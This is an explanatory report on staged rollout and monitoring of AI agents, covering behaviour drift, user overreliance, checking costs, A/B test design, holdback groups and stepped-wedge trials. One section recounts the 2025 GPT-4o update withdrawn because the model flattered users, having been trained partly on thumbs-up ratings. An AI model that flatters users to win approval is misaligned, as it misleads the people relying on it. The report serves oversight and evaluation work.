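# Staged rollout and monitoring of deployed AI agents: detecting drift in behaviour and user reliance

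## What staged rollout is, what can drift, and when reliance is warranted

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or placing orders. Organisations often release agents through a staged rollout, in which they give a new system, or an update to an existing one, to successively larger groups of users. At each stage they decide whether to widen the release, hold it or withdraw it. Withdrawing an update usually means a rollback, which returns users to the earlier version. The organisation in charge may be the developer, which builds the model or product, or a deployer, which puts it to use, such as a bank that gives its programmers a coding agent.

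Staged rollout comes from ordinary software. Li, Mao and Bojinov describe a phased release as a sequence of A/B tests, which randomly assign each user one of two versions. The group with the new version grows until everyone has it or the firm drops it. In *SQR*, Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) name speed, quality and risk as the three things a firm has to balance while it increases the share of users with the new version. A slow rollout limits how many people a faulty update can hurt, but it also delays a good update for the people who would benefit.

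Another reason to roll out agents slowly and keep monitoring them is that some changes appear only after weeks of real work. For example, an agent that books travel may begin to favour one airline, or its users may stop reading the itineraries before it pays for them.

### The stages, and the decision at each

Rollouts differ, but they commonly start with the organisation's own staff using the agent for their daily work, a practice called dogfooding. The organisation then decides whether the agent is ready for outsiders. Staff catch crashes and gross misbehaviour, but they are poor stand-ins for customers because they know the product's weak spots and work around them.

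The next stage uses invited testers, who are outsiders who have agreed to try an unfinished product. They bring real tasks, and the organisation decides whether the agent copes with them and which permissions it should have. As volunteers, the testers are probably keener and more forgiving than the average user.

At the third stage, a small random share of ordinary users gets the new version. This stage is the first to allow a fair comparison, because users' enthusiasm doesn't affect who is in the group. If the comparison looks good, the share grows in steps towards all users. Some organisations keep a holdback group, a random set of users who stay on the old version for a long time, so that slow effects can be detected by comparison.

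Software teams often set the rule for this decision in advance. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) gives one for a conversational system. Each of three layers of tests yields a verdict: promote if every quality check in the layer passes, hold if some fail but at least 60% pass, and roll back if fewer than 60% pass. A rollback verdict in any layer blocks the release, and a hold sends it to people for a decision. In the pipeline the paper describes, only the first layer acts as an automatic gate. O'Reilly's *Best Practices* describes experimentation platforms that automatically increase the new version's share in steps while guardrail metrics (measures that must not get worse) stay within safe limits, and that restore the old version when they do not.

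Two additions to staged rollout, shadow deployment and limits on what a trial version may do, matter more for agents than for web pages. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) places shadow deployment before any activation. The candidate runs alongside the current version and receives the same live input, but its outputs control nothing, so engineers can compare the two without risk. Because users never respond to the candidate, a shadow run can't measure reliance. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a trial stage with bounded traffic, permissions or workload, an explicit stop condition, and a person or body with the authority to stop the trial. It also requires that the candidate not modify itself during the trial, since otherwise the version under observation would no longer be the one that passed the tests.

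The same paper states that restoring an agent's old configuration does not unsend an email or recover a deleted file, so an agent with consequential tools needs separate procedures for undoing its actions. A rollback presumably does not reset users' habits either. People who stopped checking the agent's work under the new version may well still not check it under the old one.

A staged rollout can also let a bad release through, because it protects only against the faults that somebody has chosen to measure. OpenAI had to fully roll back an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI wrote that tests before release had generally looked good and that the small number of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, but the company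 launched because of the users' response. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later decided that behavioural problems of this kind would be enough to block a launch.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) points out that the literature on staged releases mostly concerns software that firms judge by engagement or system metrics. Little formal work has examined how well it applies to models in a changing environment. If the tasks people bring shift during the trial, the comparison is less reliable.

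### Three things that can change

Behaviour drift is any change over time in what a deployed agent does or favours, whether or not anyone intended it. It can happen because a developer swaps the underlying model or edits the agent's standing instructions, because the agent accumulates memory of past sessions, or because a website it depends on changes its layout. Some drift is harmless and some is an improvement. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends detecting drift with tools that monitor the distribution of tool calls (how often the agent uses each of its tools) and trigger new tests when that distribution changes.

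Users' behaviour can change even if the agent's does not. With tenure (the time or number of sessions they have spent with a product), people learn which requests work, hand over harder jobs and may check less. They may also switch on auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking each time. The preferences they state at the outset are a weak guide to these changes. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which preferences that users stated at the start of a session often diverged from their behaviour and drifted over time. The average rate of checking can also fall without any individual changing if the most careful users leave, which is called a composition effect.

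The third change is in how well users' reliance matches the agent's reliability, and this is the change that determines how much harm gets through. Judging it requires both the error rate and the rate of checking, because users may cut their checking faster than errors fall, but a better agent also needs less checking.

Tracking both the average error rate and the average checking rate can still miss a rise in undetected errors. Suppose an agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 actions, and its users check 400 of those actions and catch every error they look at. They have learned from experience where errors are likely, so they catch 40 and miss 10. Then an update moves the errors to other kinds of task. The agent still makes 50 errors and the users still check 400 actions, but their checks are now no more likely to land on errors than on correct actions, so they catch 20 and miss 30. The numbers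 are invented, but the mechanism has some support. Zhu and colleagues conclude from research on human-agent interaction that people can adapt to systematic, predictable errors but not to random ones.

### Reliance and trust

Reliance here means acting on an agent's output, or letting the agent act, without independently checking. For example, a programmer who accepts a code change without reading or testing it is relying on the agent. Whether reliance is warranted depends on how often the agent makes errors, how much harm an error would do and how much effort checking takes. Overreliance is reliance that is not warranted, and underreliance is checking the agent's work, or refusing to use the agent, when relying on it would have been better.

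The vocabulary comes from research on cockpits, ships and process plants. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and they attributed much of it to false alarms. Abuse is the automation of a function by designers or managers without regard for its effect on human performance.

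*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, examines why people come to misuse automation. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (a machine or a person) will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour that trust guides but does not determine, because workload, self-confidence, time pressure and the effort of switching the automation on also affect it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

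The central idea in their review is calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trusting automation beyond its capability is overtrust and can lead to misuse, while trusting it too little is distrust and can lead to disuse. They also describe temporal specificity, which matters for rollouts because it is how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. When it is low, trust lags behind those changes, so a user's trust may still reflect what the system could do last month.

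Lee and See also explain how the delay can reinforce itself. People mostly have to rely on automation to see how it performs, so reliance can help trust grow. But people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so trust can keep growing despite occasional faults that nobody notices. Low trust can also persist. An operator who takes back manual control of a pump no longer sees the automatic controller at work, which may be why trust does not fully recover when the controller improves. In time-series work that the review reports, a fault's effect on trust was largest immediately and then faded, and the equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in the overall patterns of operators' reliance.

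It is unclear how far this carries over to present-day agents. A pump controller does one job and its operator can learn its limits, whereas an agent built on a language model does hundreds of jobs, some better than others, and its developer can replace the model overnight. These differences should make calibration harder, but the older experiments cannot show whether they do.

Recent research on AI advice has tried to measure reliance case by case, but Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental studies and found no settled measure. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, in which following wrong advice is overreliance and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Another ten used a stricter test that requires the person's own answer before the advice arrives, so that researchers can see whether the advice changed it. The two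 methods treat some ordinary cases differently. If a person is wrong, receives the same wrong answer from the AI and sticks with it, the traditional view counts this as overreliance. The stricter test leaves the case out because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can infer reliance from the outcome when the person and the AI already agree.

Both approaches are harder to apply to agents, because the agent often does the job without the user ever forming an answer of their own. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about language models in general, whose back-and-forth use has no clear moment at which a person accepts or rejects advice. Raees and Papangelis add that few studies follow how reliance develops over time, which is what a team running a rollout needs to know.

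Scoring each case by its outcome can also count reasonable reliance as a mistake. If someone lets an agent rename a thousand holiday photographs without looking and then finds one misnamed, they have followed a wrong output, but it would be odd to say they should have checked all thousand. Whether reliance was warranted depends on what a sensible person would have expected beforehand, and that expectation can be written down.

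### When a check pays

Let e be the agent's error rate, d the chance that a check catches an error that is there, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of checking. The user pays c every time. The check saves something only if there is an error (chance e) and the check catches it (chance d), and then it saves L. The expected saving is e·d·L, so a check pays when

e·d·L > c.

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error takes two hours to fix later. If the agent's error rate is 5%, a check saves an expected 0.05 × 0.8 × 120 = 4.8 minutes, so it is worth making. At 1%, it saves just under one minute, less than the check takes. But even at 1%, a check is worth making for any action whose failure would take more than 250 minutes to fix. The right rate of checking therefore depends on the action as well as the agent's error rate, and can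 vary even for one user on one day.

The simple rule ignores the effort of redoing the work when a check catches an error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes that effort in its model, and if w stands for it, the condition becomes e·d·(L − w) > c. The simple rule also ignores the chance that a check raises a false alarm and spoils good work.

Checks also vary in depth. In the same paper, they require more resources as they go from a glance for obvious errors to independent recomputation or a call to an expert. The added benefit of each deeper level has to justify the extra resources. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives the corresponding rule for automatic checks in chains of agents: move to the next level only if its extra cost is no more than the loss, times the probability of an error the check could catch,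 times the gain in detection. With a 5% error rate and a loss of 120 minutes, a one-minute skim that catches 40% of errors saves 2.4 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile. A ten-minute review that catches 90% takes nine more minutes than the skim but saves only three more, so it is not. If the loss were eight hours, the review would save 12 more minutes than the skim and would be worthwhile.

When time for checking is short, the order of checks matters. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the best way to use a fixed amount of resources is to start with the checks expected to reduce error the most. This result applies to machine verifiers and to checks that each use the same amount of resources.

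### How reliance can outrun an improving agent

The same quantities give the number of errors that get through. In N actions the agent makes N·e errors. If users check a share r of the actions, and their checks fall on errors no more and no less often than on sound work, they catch a fraction r·d of those errors. What remains undetected is

N·e·(1 − r·d).

Suppose the agent's error rate then falls from 10% to 5%. Its users notice, relax, and leave 60% of its actions unchecked, up from 20%.

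| Per 1,000 actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 50 |
| Actions checked | 800 | 400 |
| Undetected errors if checks catch everything (d = 1) | 20 | 30 |
| Undetected errors if checks catch 80% (d = 0.8) | 36 | 34 |

With perfect checks, undetected errors rise from 20 to 30 because the unchecked share tripled, from 20% to 60%, while the agent's error rate only halved. At the new error rate, any unchecked share above 40% lets more errors through than at the start.

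They were not necessarily wrong to check less. Suppose a check takes one minute and an undetected error loses 15. At the new error rate, a perfect check saves 45 seconds on average, so skipping it is warranted. The total time spent on checks and lost to errors falls from 1,100 minutes to 850, even though more errors go undetected. If an undetected error loses 100 minutes instead, checking less is overreliance, because the total rises from 2,800 minutes to 3,400, while checking everything would have taken 1,000. The number of undetected errors is the same in both cases, so that count alone can't show whether reliance is warranted.

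The last row of the table shows that the result depends on d. When checks catch only 80% of errors, the same change in habits leaves slightly fewer errors undetected than before, because the checks that users gave up would have caught fewer errors. Above about 83%, the change leaves more errors undetected. Evaluators therefore need some estimate of how well users check, as well as a record of how often, to tell whether a change in habits lets more errors through.

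The chance of catching an error, d, is also likely to change. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors become harder to detect as AI systems become more capable, because the outputs look more convincing. If d fell from 90% to 60% while the agent improved as above, undetected errors would rise from 28 to 38 per 1,000 actions.

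## Staged rollouts and A/B tests

During a rollout, some users have the new version of an agent and others still have the old one. If the organisation assigns users to the two groups at random, the rollout is also an experiment. Both groups use the agent over the same period, with the same holidays and outages, so a difference too large to be chance is very probably due to the update. The organisation can then test whether the update changed the error rate, how often users check the agent's work, or both.

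*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a staged rollout scheme at the ride-hailing company Uber. In its example, 1% of users get a new feature on the first day, 5% on the second, then 20%, then 50%, then everyone. On each day except the last, a control group of the same size keeps the old version, and analysts ignore any remaining users.

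Ignoring most of the data avoids an error called Simpson's paradox. Suppose people use auto-approve in 20% of a coding agent's Friday sessions and 30% of its Saturday sessions, whichever version they have. There are 100,000 sessions a day, and the new version's share rises from 1% on Friday to 50% on Saturday. Over the two days together, auto-approve is on in 29.8% of the new version's sessions and 23.4% of the old version's. The update didn't change how often people use auto-approve; the rates differ because nearly all of the new version's sessions happened on Saturday. Comparing groups of equal size on each day removes this false difference.

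The Uber example tracks successful logins, orders and crashes. These measures suit a rollout whose purpose, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, is to find out whether a feature breaks anything. Reliance is harder to detect than a crash, which shows up within minutes. When a user stops reading the agent's work, there is no error message, and most dashboards show that user as a satisfied customer.

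### Assigning requests, users or organisations

The organisation has to decide what to assign at random. The easiest option is to send each request to a randomly chosen version of the agent. This produces a lot of data quickly and works well for measuring the agent's own errors. It works poorly for measuring reliance, because users carry the habits they form with one version into their next request, which the other version may answer.

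Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show how a trial can underestimate the effect of a tool that recommends decisions to people, such as diagnoses to doctors. In one of their models, the chance that a person agrees with the tool rises with past exposure to it. Suppose doctors would agree with 60% of its recommendations without seeing them. Seeing a recommendation adds 10 percentage points at first, and long exposure adds up to 20 more. If the hospital shows every recommendation, agreement settles at 90%, a rise of 30 points. If a trial shows a random half, doctors build up only half the exposure, so agreement settles at 80% for the recommendations they see and stays at 60% for the rest. The trial therefore measures a rise of only 20 points. These numbers are invented, but under this model such a trial would underestimate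 the rise, and the missing 10 points include agreement with wrong advice.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over repeated use.

Assigning each user to a single version fixes this, because each person's habits then form under only that version. But habits also spread between people. A programmer in the new group may tell a colleague in the old group that auto-approve is safe now, or the two may share a settings file. If auto-approval rises by 10 points in the new group and this spread raises it by 3 points in the old group, the measured difference is only 7 points.

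Assigning whole organisations keeps most of this spread inside one group. It requires many more users, because colleagues resemble each other and each additional one adds less information. It also cannot reveal effects that depend on the total number of users. An agent that favours one airline barely affects fares when 1% of customers have it, but might affect them noticeably when all customers do. Scale can also cause technical problems. In the Penda Health clinics in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the tool slowed down badly as simultaneous requests increased, which testing before deployment had not shown.

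### Measures and thresholds fixed in advance

Someone who checks a dashboard every day will eventually see an alarming difference, even between two identical versions. The usual 5% significance test gives a false alarm one time in twenty if analysts look once. If they look five times, evenly spaced, and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%.

Zhao and colleagues therefore use a sequential test, which allows continuous monitoring by requiring stronger evidence at every check. This makes the results less precise. Under their formula, the 95% margin of error is at least one and a half times as wide as that of a test read only once. They also found that the method gave too many false alarms when it treated every session as independent, because one person's sessions resemble each other. When they instead estimated the variation between groups of users,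 the false alarm rate stayed below 5%, even with hourly checks for a week.

A team running a staged rollout can decide in advance the smallest deterioration that should trigger an alert, and release the feature to everyone only once the test has enough data to detect a change of that size. Otherwise, the absence of alerts may only mean that few people have tried the feature.

For reliance, a threshold on auto-approval alone is not enough, because a rise may be warranted. Under a more useful rule, the team would hold the rollout if auto-approval rose by more than two points, unless a check of sampled unreviewed actions showed that fewer errors were getting through. Writing the rule down beforehand also stops the team from deciding, after seeing the results, that a measure that got worse was unimportant.

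### How much a small stage can detect

Suppose a certain failure occurs in a share p of sessions. The chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives, very nearly,

p = 3/n.

If a failure does not appear in 3,000 sessions, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 1 in 1,000. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions has about a three in four chance of not appearing in a trial of that size. The organisation needs about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing such a failure at least once.

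For a product with a million sessions a day, a 1% stage supplies 30,000 sessions in three days. After full release, a failure that affects one in 10,000 sessions would happen about 100 times a day. If monitoring catches only half of such failures, the number of sessions needed to detect one doubles to about 60,000.

Both calculations assume independent sessions. If the 3,000 clean sessions came from 100 people, and the failure depends on how a person has set up their computer, the trial contains only 100 independent observations. The upper bound on the share of people affected is about 3%.

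Comparing two groups takes a different formula. To detect a change from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means the test will detect a real change of this size four times in five.

| Change to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Users on auto-approve, 20% to 25% | 1,100 users |
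| Users on auto-approve, 20% to 22% | 6,500 users |
| Users on auto-approve, 20% to 21% | 25,600 users |
| Actions with an undetected error, 1.0% to 1.2% | 43,000 actions |

Halving the change to be detected roughly quadruples the number of users needed. The measurement in the last row takes the most work. Auto-approvals can be counted from logs, but somebody has to examine the 43,000 actions in each group to find the errors that users missed. A developer with millions of users might be able to do this with automatic graders, but a bank with 300 programmers can't.

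Assigning whole organisations rather than individual users increases the required sample size again. The standard correction multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of users per organisation and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between organisations. With 50 users per organisation and ρ at 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so the 6,500 users needed in each group become about 22,400, or nearly 450 organisations.

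### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a large enough sample does not help if the fault improves the metric being tested. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw. That update was to a chat assistant, not an agent, but developers of agents also collect ratings and count returning users.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The update made new use of memory, fresher data and user feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an added training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

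Before launch, the offline tests and the A/B test favoured the update, but some expert testers were uneasy, mainly about its tone and style. The offline tests used fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy (the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them). The A/B test compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

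Accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone did call the candidate too sycophantic. By that account, the candidate won the A/B test because its users came back more often, and management approved it because of those engagement figures despite the team's warning.

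The release then went as follows.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Watched early use and feedback, concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was not acceptable, and changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
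| Friday 2 May | Published its longer account |

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update reached all users within two days of reaching the first ordinary users, in a product that 500 million people used each week. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have changed the decision, because the same measures could well have shown good ratings for another month.

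Approval data favoured the launch because people rate an answer when they read it, before they see its consequences. Someone who is told that a poor business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up at once and discover the plan's flaws months later, when they are no longer being asked for a rating. The ratings were also used both as a training signal and as a measure in the A/B test. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up would be expected to do well in a test that counted them, so the test was a weak check on that part of the training.

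Besides treating such behaviour as grounds to block a launch, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests and sometimes add an early phase for volunteers. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations, and to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Around the time of an October 2025 update, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced that emotional reliance would join the standard safety tests for future models. The documentation for GPT-5.1 lists the new test as part of the review before deployment. OpenAI had known of the risk since at least August 2024, when *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact* reported that the GPT-4o system card described early users whose language suggested a bond with the model.

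In the test, language models grade whether a model's replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. According to OpenAI's own figures in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, the October update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80% across the company's work on mental and emotional distress.

A test of replies can catch a model that encourages dependence before anyone uses it, which the April process could not do. But the test does not observe users, so it can't show whether they become dependent. Emotional dependence also differs from failing to check an agent's work. The incentive that favoured the April update remains, as The Decoder reports that OpenAI still treats the number of returning users as a key measure of success.

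A restricted release can also reveal faults that nobody had written a test for. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a long-running model that year exposed failures that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access and later restored it in limited form.

### Slow changes and holdback groups

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities, who said that A/B tests typically run for between three days and three months. An effect can change a good deal after the test ends.

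One cause is novelty, which *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) defines as a desire to use new technology that fades with time. The paper also describes the opposite pattern, primacy, in which engagement grows as people adopt the technology. With an agent, both could happen at once. Users might try it on everything and read its work closely out of curiosity in the first week, then settle on a few tasks and stop reading by the tenth. A one-week test would then overstate both use and checking.

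The specialists were not greatly worried about short tests, because most thought that effects rarely change sign over time. Netflix found that in 95% of 200 A/B tests, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months. Effects change in size more often. When Pinterest added notification badges, the number of daily users rose by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. The specialists disagreed about how often novelty alone would change a decision.

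However, that evidence is mainly about engagement and revenue, and the exceptions matter more for reliance. Reversals occur most often when a change affects the quality of what people see. Facebook kept a random group of users on a feed with fewer of its quality filters, including those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (items shown to them). After two years they were less active. When Microsoft worsened Bing's search results in an experiment, people put more effort into rewording their searches, but gradually lost confidence and came back less. In both cases, the extra activity could have looked like success in a short test.

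Neither case shows that people who rely too heavily on an agent will eventually stop using it. They may never learn which errors they missed, in which case they would still be satisfied after a two-year test. Long tests therefore need to measure undetected errors, just as short ones do.

Slow change also makes detection harder. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the effect of a social media ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. Suppose an update eventually raised auto-approval from 20% to 22% on the same timetable. If the approach to 22% is exponential, only about 0.55 percentage points of the rise would be present after two weeks. Detecting that difference would take about 83,000 users in each group, compared with 6,500 once the change is complete.

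The direct remedy is to keep a holdback group for months. Facebook kept one for more than a year when it tested sending people only the relevant notifications. Those people at first spent less time on the site than the control group, but after a year they spent more.

Holdbacks leave some people without a better product and require engineers to maintain two versions. An agent's old version may also stop working properly as the websites and tools around it change, which would make the new version's improvement look larger than it is.

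Another difficulty, which Sigerson and colleagues raise, is that the new version rarely stays the same. If a developer updates an agent eight times in six months, the holdback shows the combined effect of the updates but not which of them made users careless. Short tests of each update help to separate their effects, but miss the effects that develop slowly. The problem is worse for an agent that accumulates memory, since it can change without an update.

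Published long tests are also an unrepresentative sample, because teams usually stop an experiment early if its effect is very large, whether positive or negative, and reserve long holdbacks for their most important changes. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce, so the general reassurance about short tests rests partly on the specialists' experience. They still conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment and that even a few are worth having.

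### Random start dates

An organisation that wants everyone to have the system eventually can use a stepped-wedge design, in which groups of users or organisations start on randomly ordered dates until all have it. Until the last group starts, analysts can compare the groups that have the system with those still waiting. A variant in *Model-assisted inference for dynamic causal effects in staggered rollout cluster randomized experiments* (2025) leaves some groups without the system throughout, which amounts to adding a holdback.

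Randomly assigning start dates helps in studying reliance because it separates the effect of users' experience with the agent from the effect of other changes over time. Suppose users check the agent's work less in October than in July. They may have grown used to the agent, or a September update may have improved it. With random start dates, analysts can compare users who started in July with those who started in October, during the same October week and on the same version of the agent. Because chance decided who started early, the difference in how much the two groups check reflects experience.

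Wang and Baiocchi define the global effect of a tool, the difference between always having it and never having it, as the sum of two effects. The immediate effect is what happens when people use the tool for the first time in a given period. The habituation effect is the difference between people who have had the tool all along and those first-time users.

An invented example shows why it helps to separate the immediate effect from habituation. In week ten, people without an agent leave 10 errors per 100 tasks, people who have just started using one leave 6, and people who have used one since week one leave 9. The immediate effect is 4 fewer errors, habituation adds 3 back, and the global effect is 1 fewer. An ordinary A/B test would measure only the global effect, so it would not show that people had lost most of the benefit as they got used to the agent. Training or a better interface might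 recover that benefit.

Wang and Baiocchi also propose a "stepped double wedge", in which some people start late and others lose the tool at random dates, so that researchers can see how well people work after it is gone. However, this design spreads participants over many small groups, so fewer contribute to each comparison. To measure the global effect alone, they recommend giving half the participants the tool throughout.

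The method also assumes that the algorithm stays fixed during the trial and that participants do not influence one another. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI agents deployed in an office.

By the end of a stepped-wedge rollout, everyone has the system, so there is no longer a group without it to compare against. *Randomization inference for stepped-wedge designs with noncompliance* (2025), which analyses a palliative care trial, therefore restricts its causal estimates to the rollout period. Evaluators can still compare early and late starters to measure the effect of experience, but the two groups' experience becomes more alike over time.

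Analysts also have to decide how the effect may grow or fade as users gain experience. If they assume it is constant from the first day, they can mistake slow learning for a weak tool. *A Framework for Parametric Time-Varying Treatment Effects* (2026) uses the example of a hypothetical hospital whose AI tool warns of dangerous drug combinations. The example assumes that the effect grows linearly, because clinicians would probably come to trust the warnings gradually. But growing trust might equally make clinicians stop thinking about combinations that the tool does not flag, so that the effect rises and then falls.

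### A stepped-wedge trial of an AI scribe

The University of Wisconsin's health system ran one of the few stepped-wedge trials of a generative AI product, a scribe that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's note. The scribe is not an agent that takes actions, but it raises the same question about user reliance, since a clinician can read the draft carefully or approve it without checking it.

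*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes 66 clinicians randomly assigned to three waves. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, the waves got access in weeks 1, 7 and 13 of a 24-week trial, and burnout fell by 20%, a reduction that lasted throughout. Every clinician had access from week 13, so randomisation alone supports a comparison with non-users for only the first 12 weeks. The claim that the benefit lasted longer depends on the statistical model.

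Clinicians in the trial used the scribe for a median of 71% of their notes, weighted by number of notes. The trial also included a survey measure of trust in AI as a secondary outcome. Neither measures reliance. A clinician who corrects every draft and one who signs every draft unread would both count as users of the scribe. Comparing the share of drafts that clinicians sign unchanged with the error rate of those drafts would come closer to measuring reliance, although even a careful reader would leave an accurate draft unchanged.

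Other hospital deployments have measured less. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes an assistant that went from a pilot with 28 physicians to the whole hospital, where 1,028 people used it over five months and 54.6% of them were active at least weekly. Those figures show that the tool had become routine, but they don't measure whether users checked its output.

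The Wisconsin team also monitored for drift in the product itself. The vendor could change the scribe without notice, so the version in week 15 might not work like the version in week 2. The team compared clinicians who had the scribe with those still waiting for it, in four-week windows that moved forward every two weeks. They tracked time spent on notes, after-hours work and use of the scribe. A significant shift in any of these would start an investigation.

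An episode in the pilot, described in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025), suggests how much such monitoring can miss. The hospital simplified its note template when it introduced the scribe, and the new template no longer listed the diagnoses entered during the visit. The accuracy of diagnostic coding fell from 79% to 35%. In the window when the problem surfaced, use of the scribe fell by about 7 percentage points and time on notes rose by 0.43 hours, but the margins of error for the changes in all three monitored measures included zero, so none met the team's threshold for an alarm. The evidence for the fault came from a manual review of 797 visits. After the team redesigned the template and retrained the clinicians, accuracy rose to 80%.

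## Repeated tests of what an agent does and favours

The monitoring in the Wisconsin scribe trial did not detect the collapse in diagnostic coding because it tracked time spent and frequency of use, not what the notes contained. To detect behaviour drift, an organisation has to examine what the agent produces. It can repeatedly give the agent a fixed set of tasks, called a probe set, to see whether its answers change, or it can sample the agent's output in real use.

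A probe set repeats the same tasks, so a change in the results can't come from users bringing different work. But it covers only those tasks. A sample of real output covers whatever people ask for, but a change in it could come from the agent or its users. If an AI travel agent books more trains in December, it may have drifted, or more of its customers may be going home for Christmas.

### Rerunning a probe set

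*RADE* (2026) measures drift between two versions of a system as the share of requests in a fixed set whose outcome changes. The outcome might be that the system answers, declines, passes the request to a person or authorises an action. A high share isn't necessarily bad, since an update may improve outcomes, but the team can inspect the requests whose outcomes changed. The measure misses a change in content when the type of outcome stays the same. If the team records only "placed an order", an agent that switches every order to a new supplier scores zero.

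Agents built on language models also vary from one run to the next, so the team needs to run the old version twice to get a baseline. If those two runs differ on 8% of tasks, and the old and new versions differ on 11%, most of the 11% is ordinary variation.

An agent's behaviour depends on more than its model, and a well-designed probe can show which part changed. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examines the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The study ran 35 releases of one coding agent's harness on the same 50 tasks, twice each, with a locally hosted model that never changed. Any lasting change in quality across those 3,500 runs should come from the harness. But each release gets only 100 runs, so if the runs are independent and about half succeed, two releases must differ by roughly 14 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.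 Comparing results task by task makes the test somewhat more sensitive, though a probe set of this size is still better at detecting a sudden drop in quality than a slow decline.

A change of settings can also look like drift. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.5 from medium to the highest level tested increased its average number of tool actions from 24.2 to 43.4. A deployer who changed that setting without recording it might mistakenly attribute the increase to a new model.

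In the best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of two chat models, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. They asked each version whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime; half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Critics objected that the test confused behaviour with ability, and the paper's data support them. The June version of GPT-4 called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, so it scored about 50% because half of them were composite. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step. The March version did so, in answers that averaged 638 characters, but the June version's answers averaged 4 characters, little more than "No". Without the instruction to reason, the March version scored only 59.6%. The update changed whether the model worked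 through the problem when asked, but the test can't show whether it was still able to do so.

The change was a real loss for a business whose software depended on those prompts, whether the model had lost a habit or an ability. A new prompt may restore a habit, but a lost ability requires a different model. Evaluators can try several phrasings of each task before concluding that a model has got worse.

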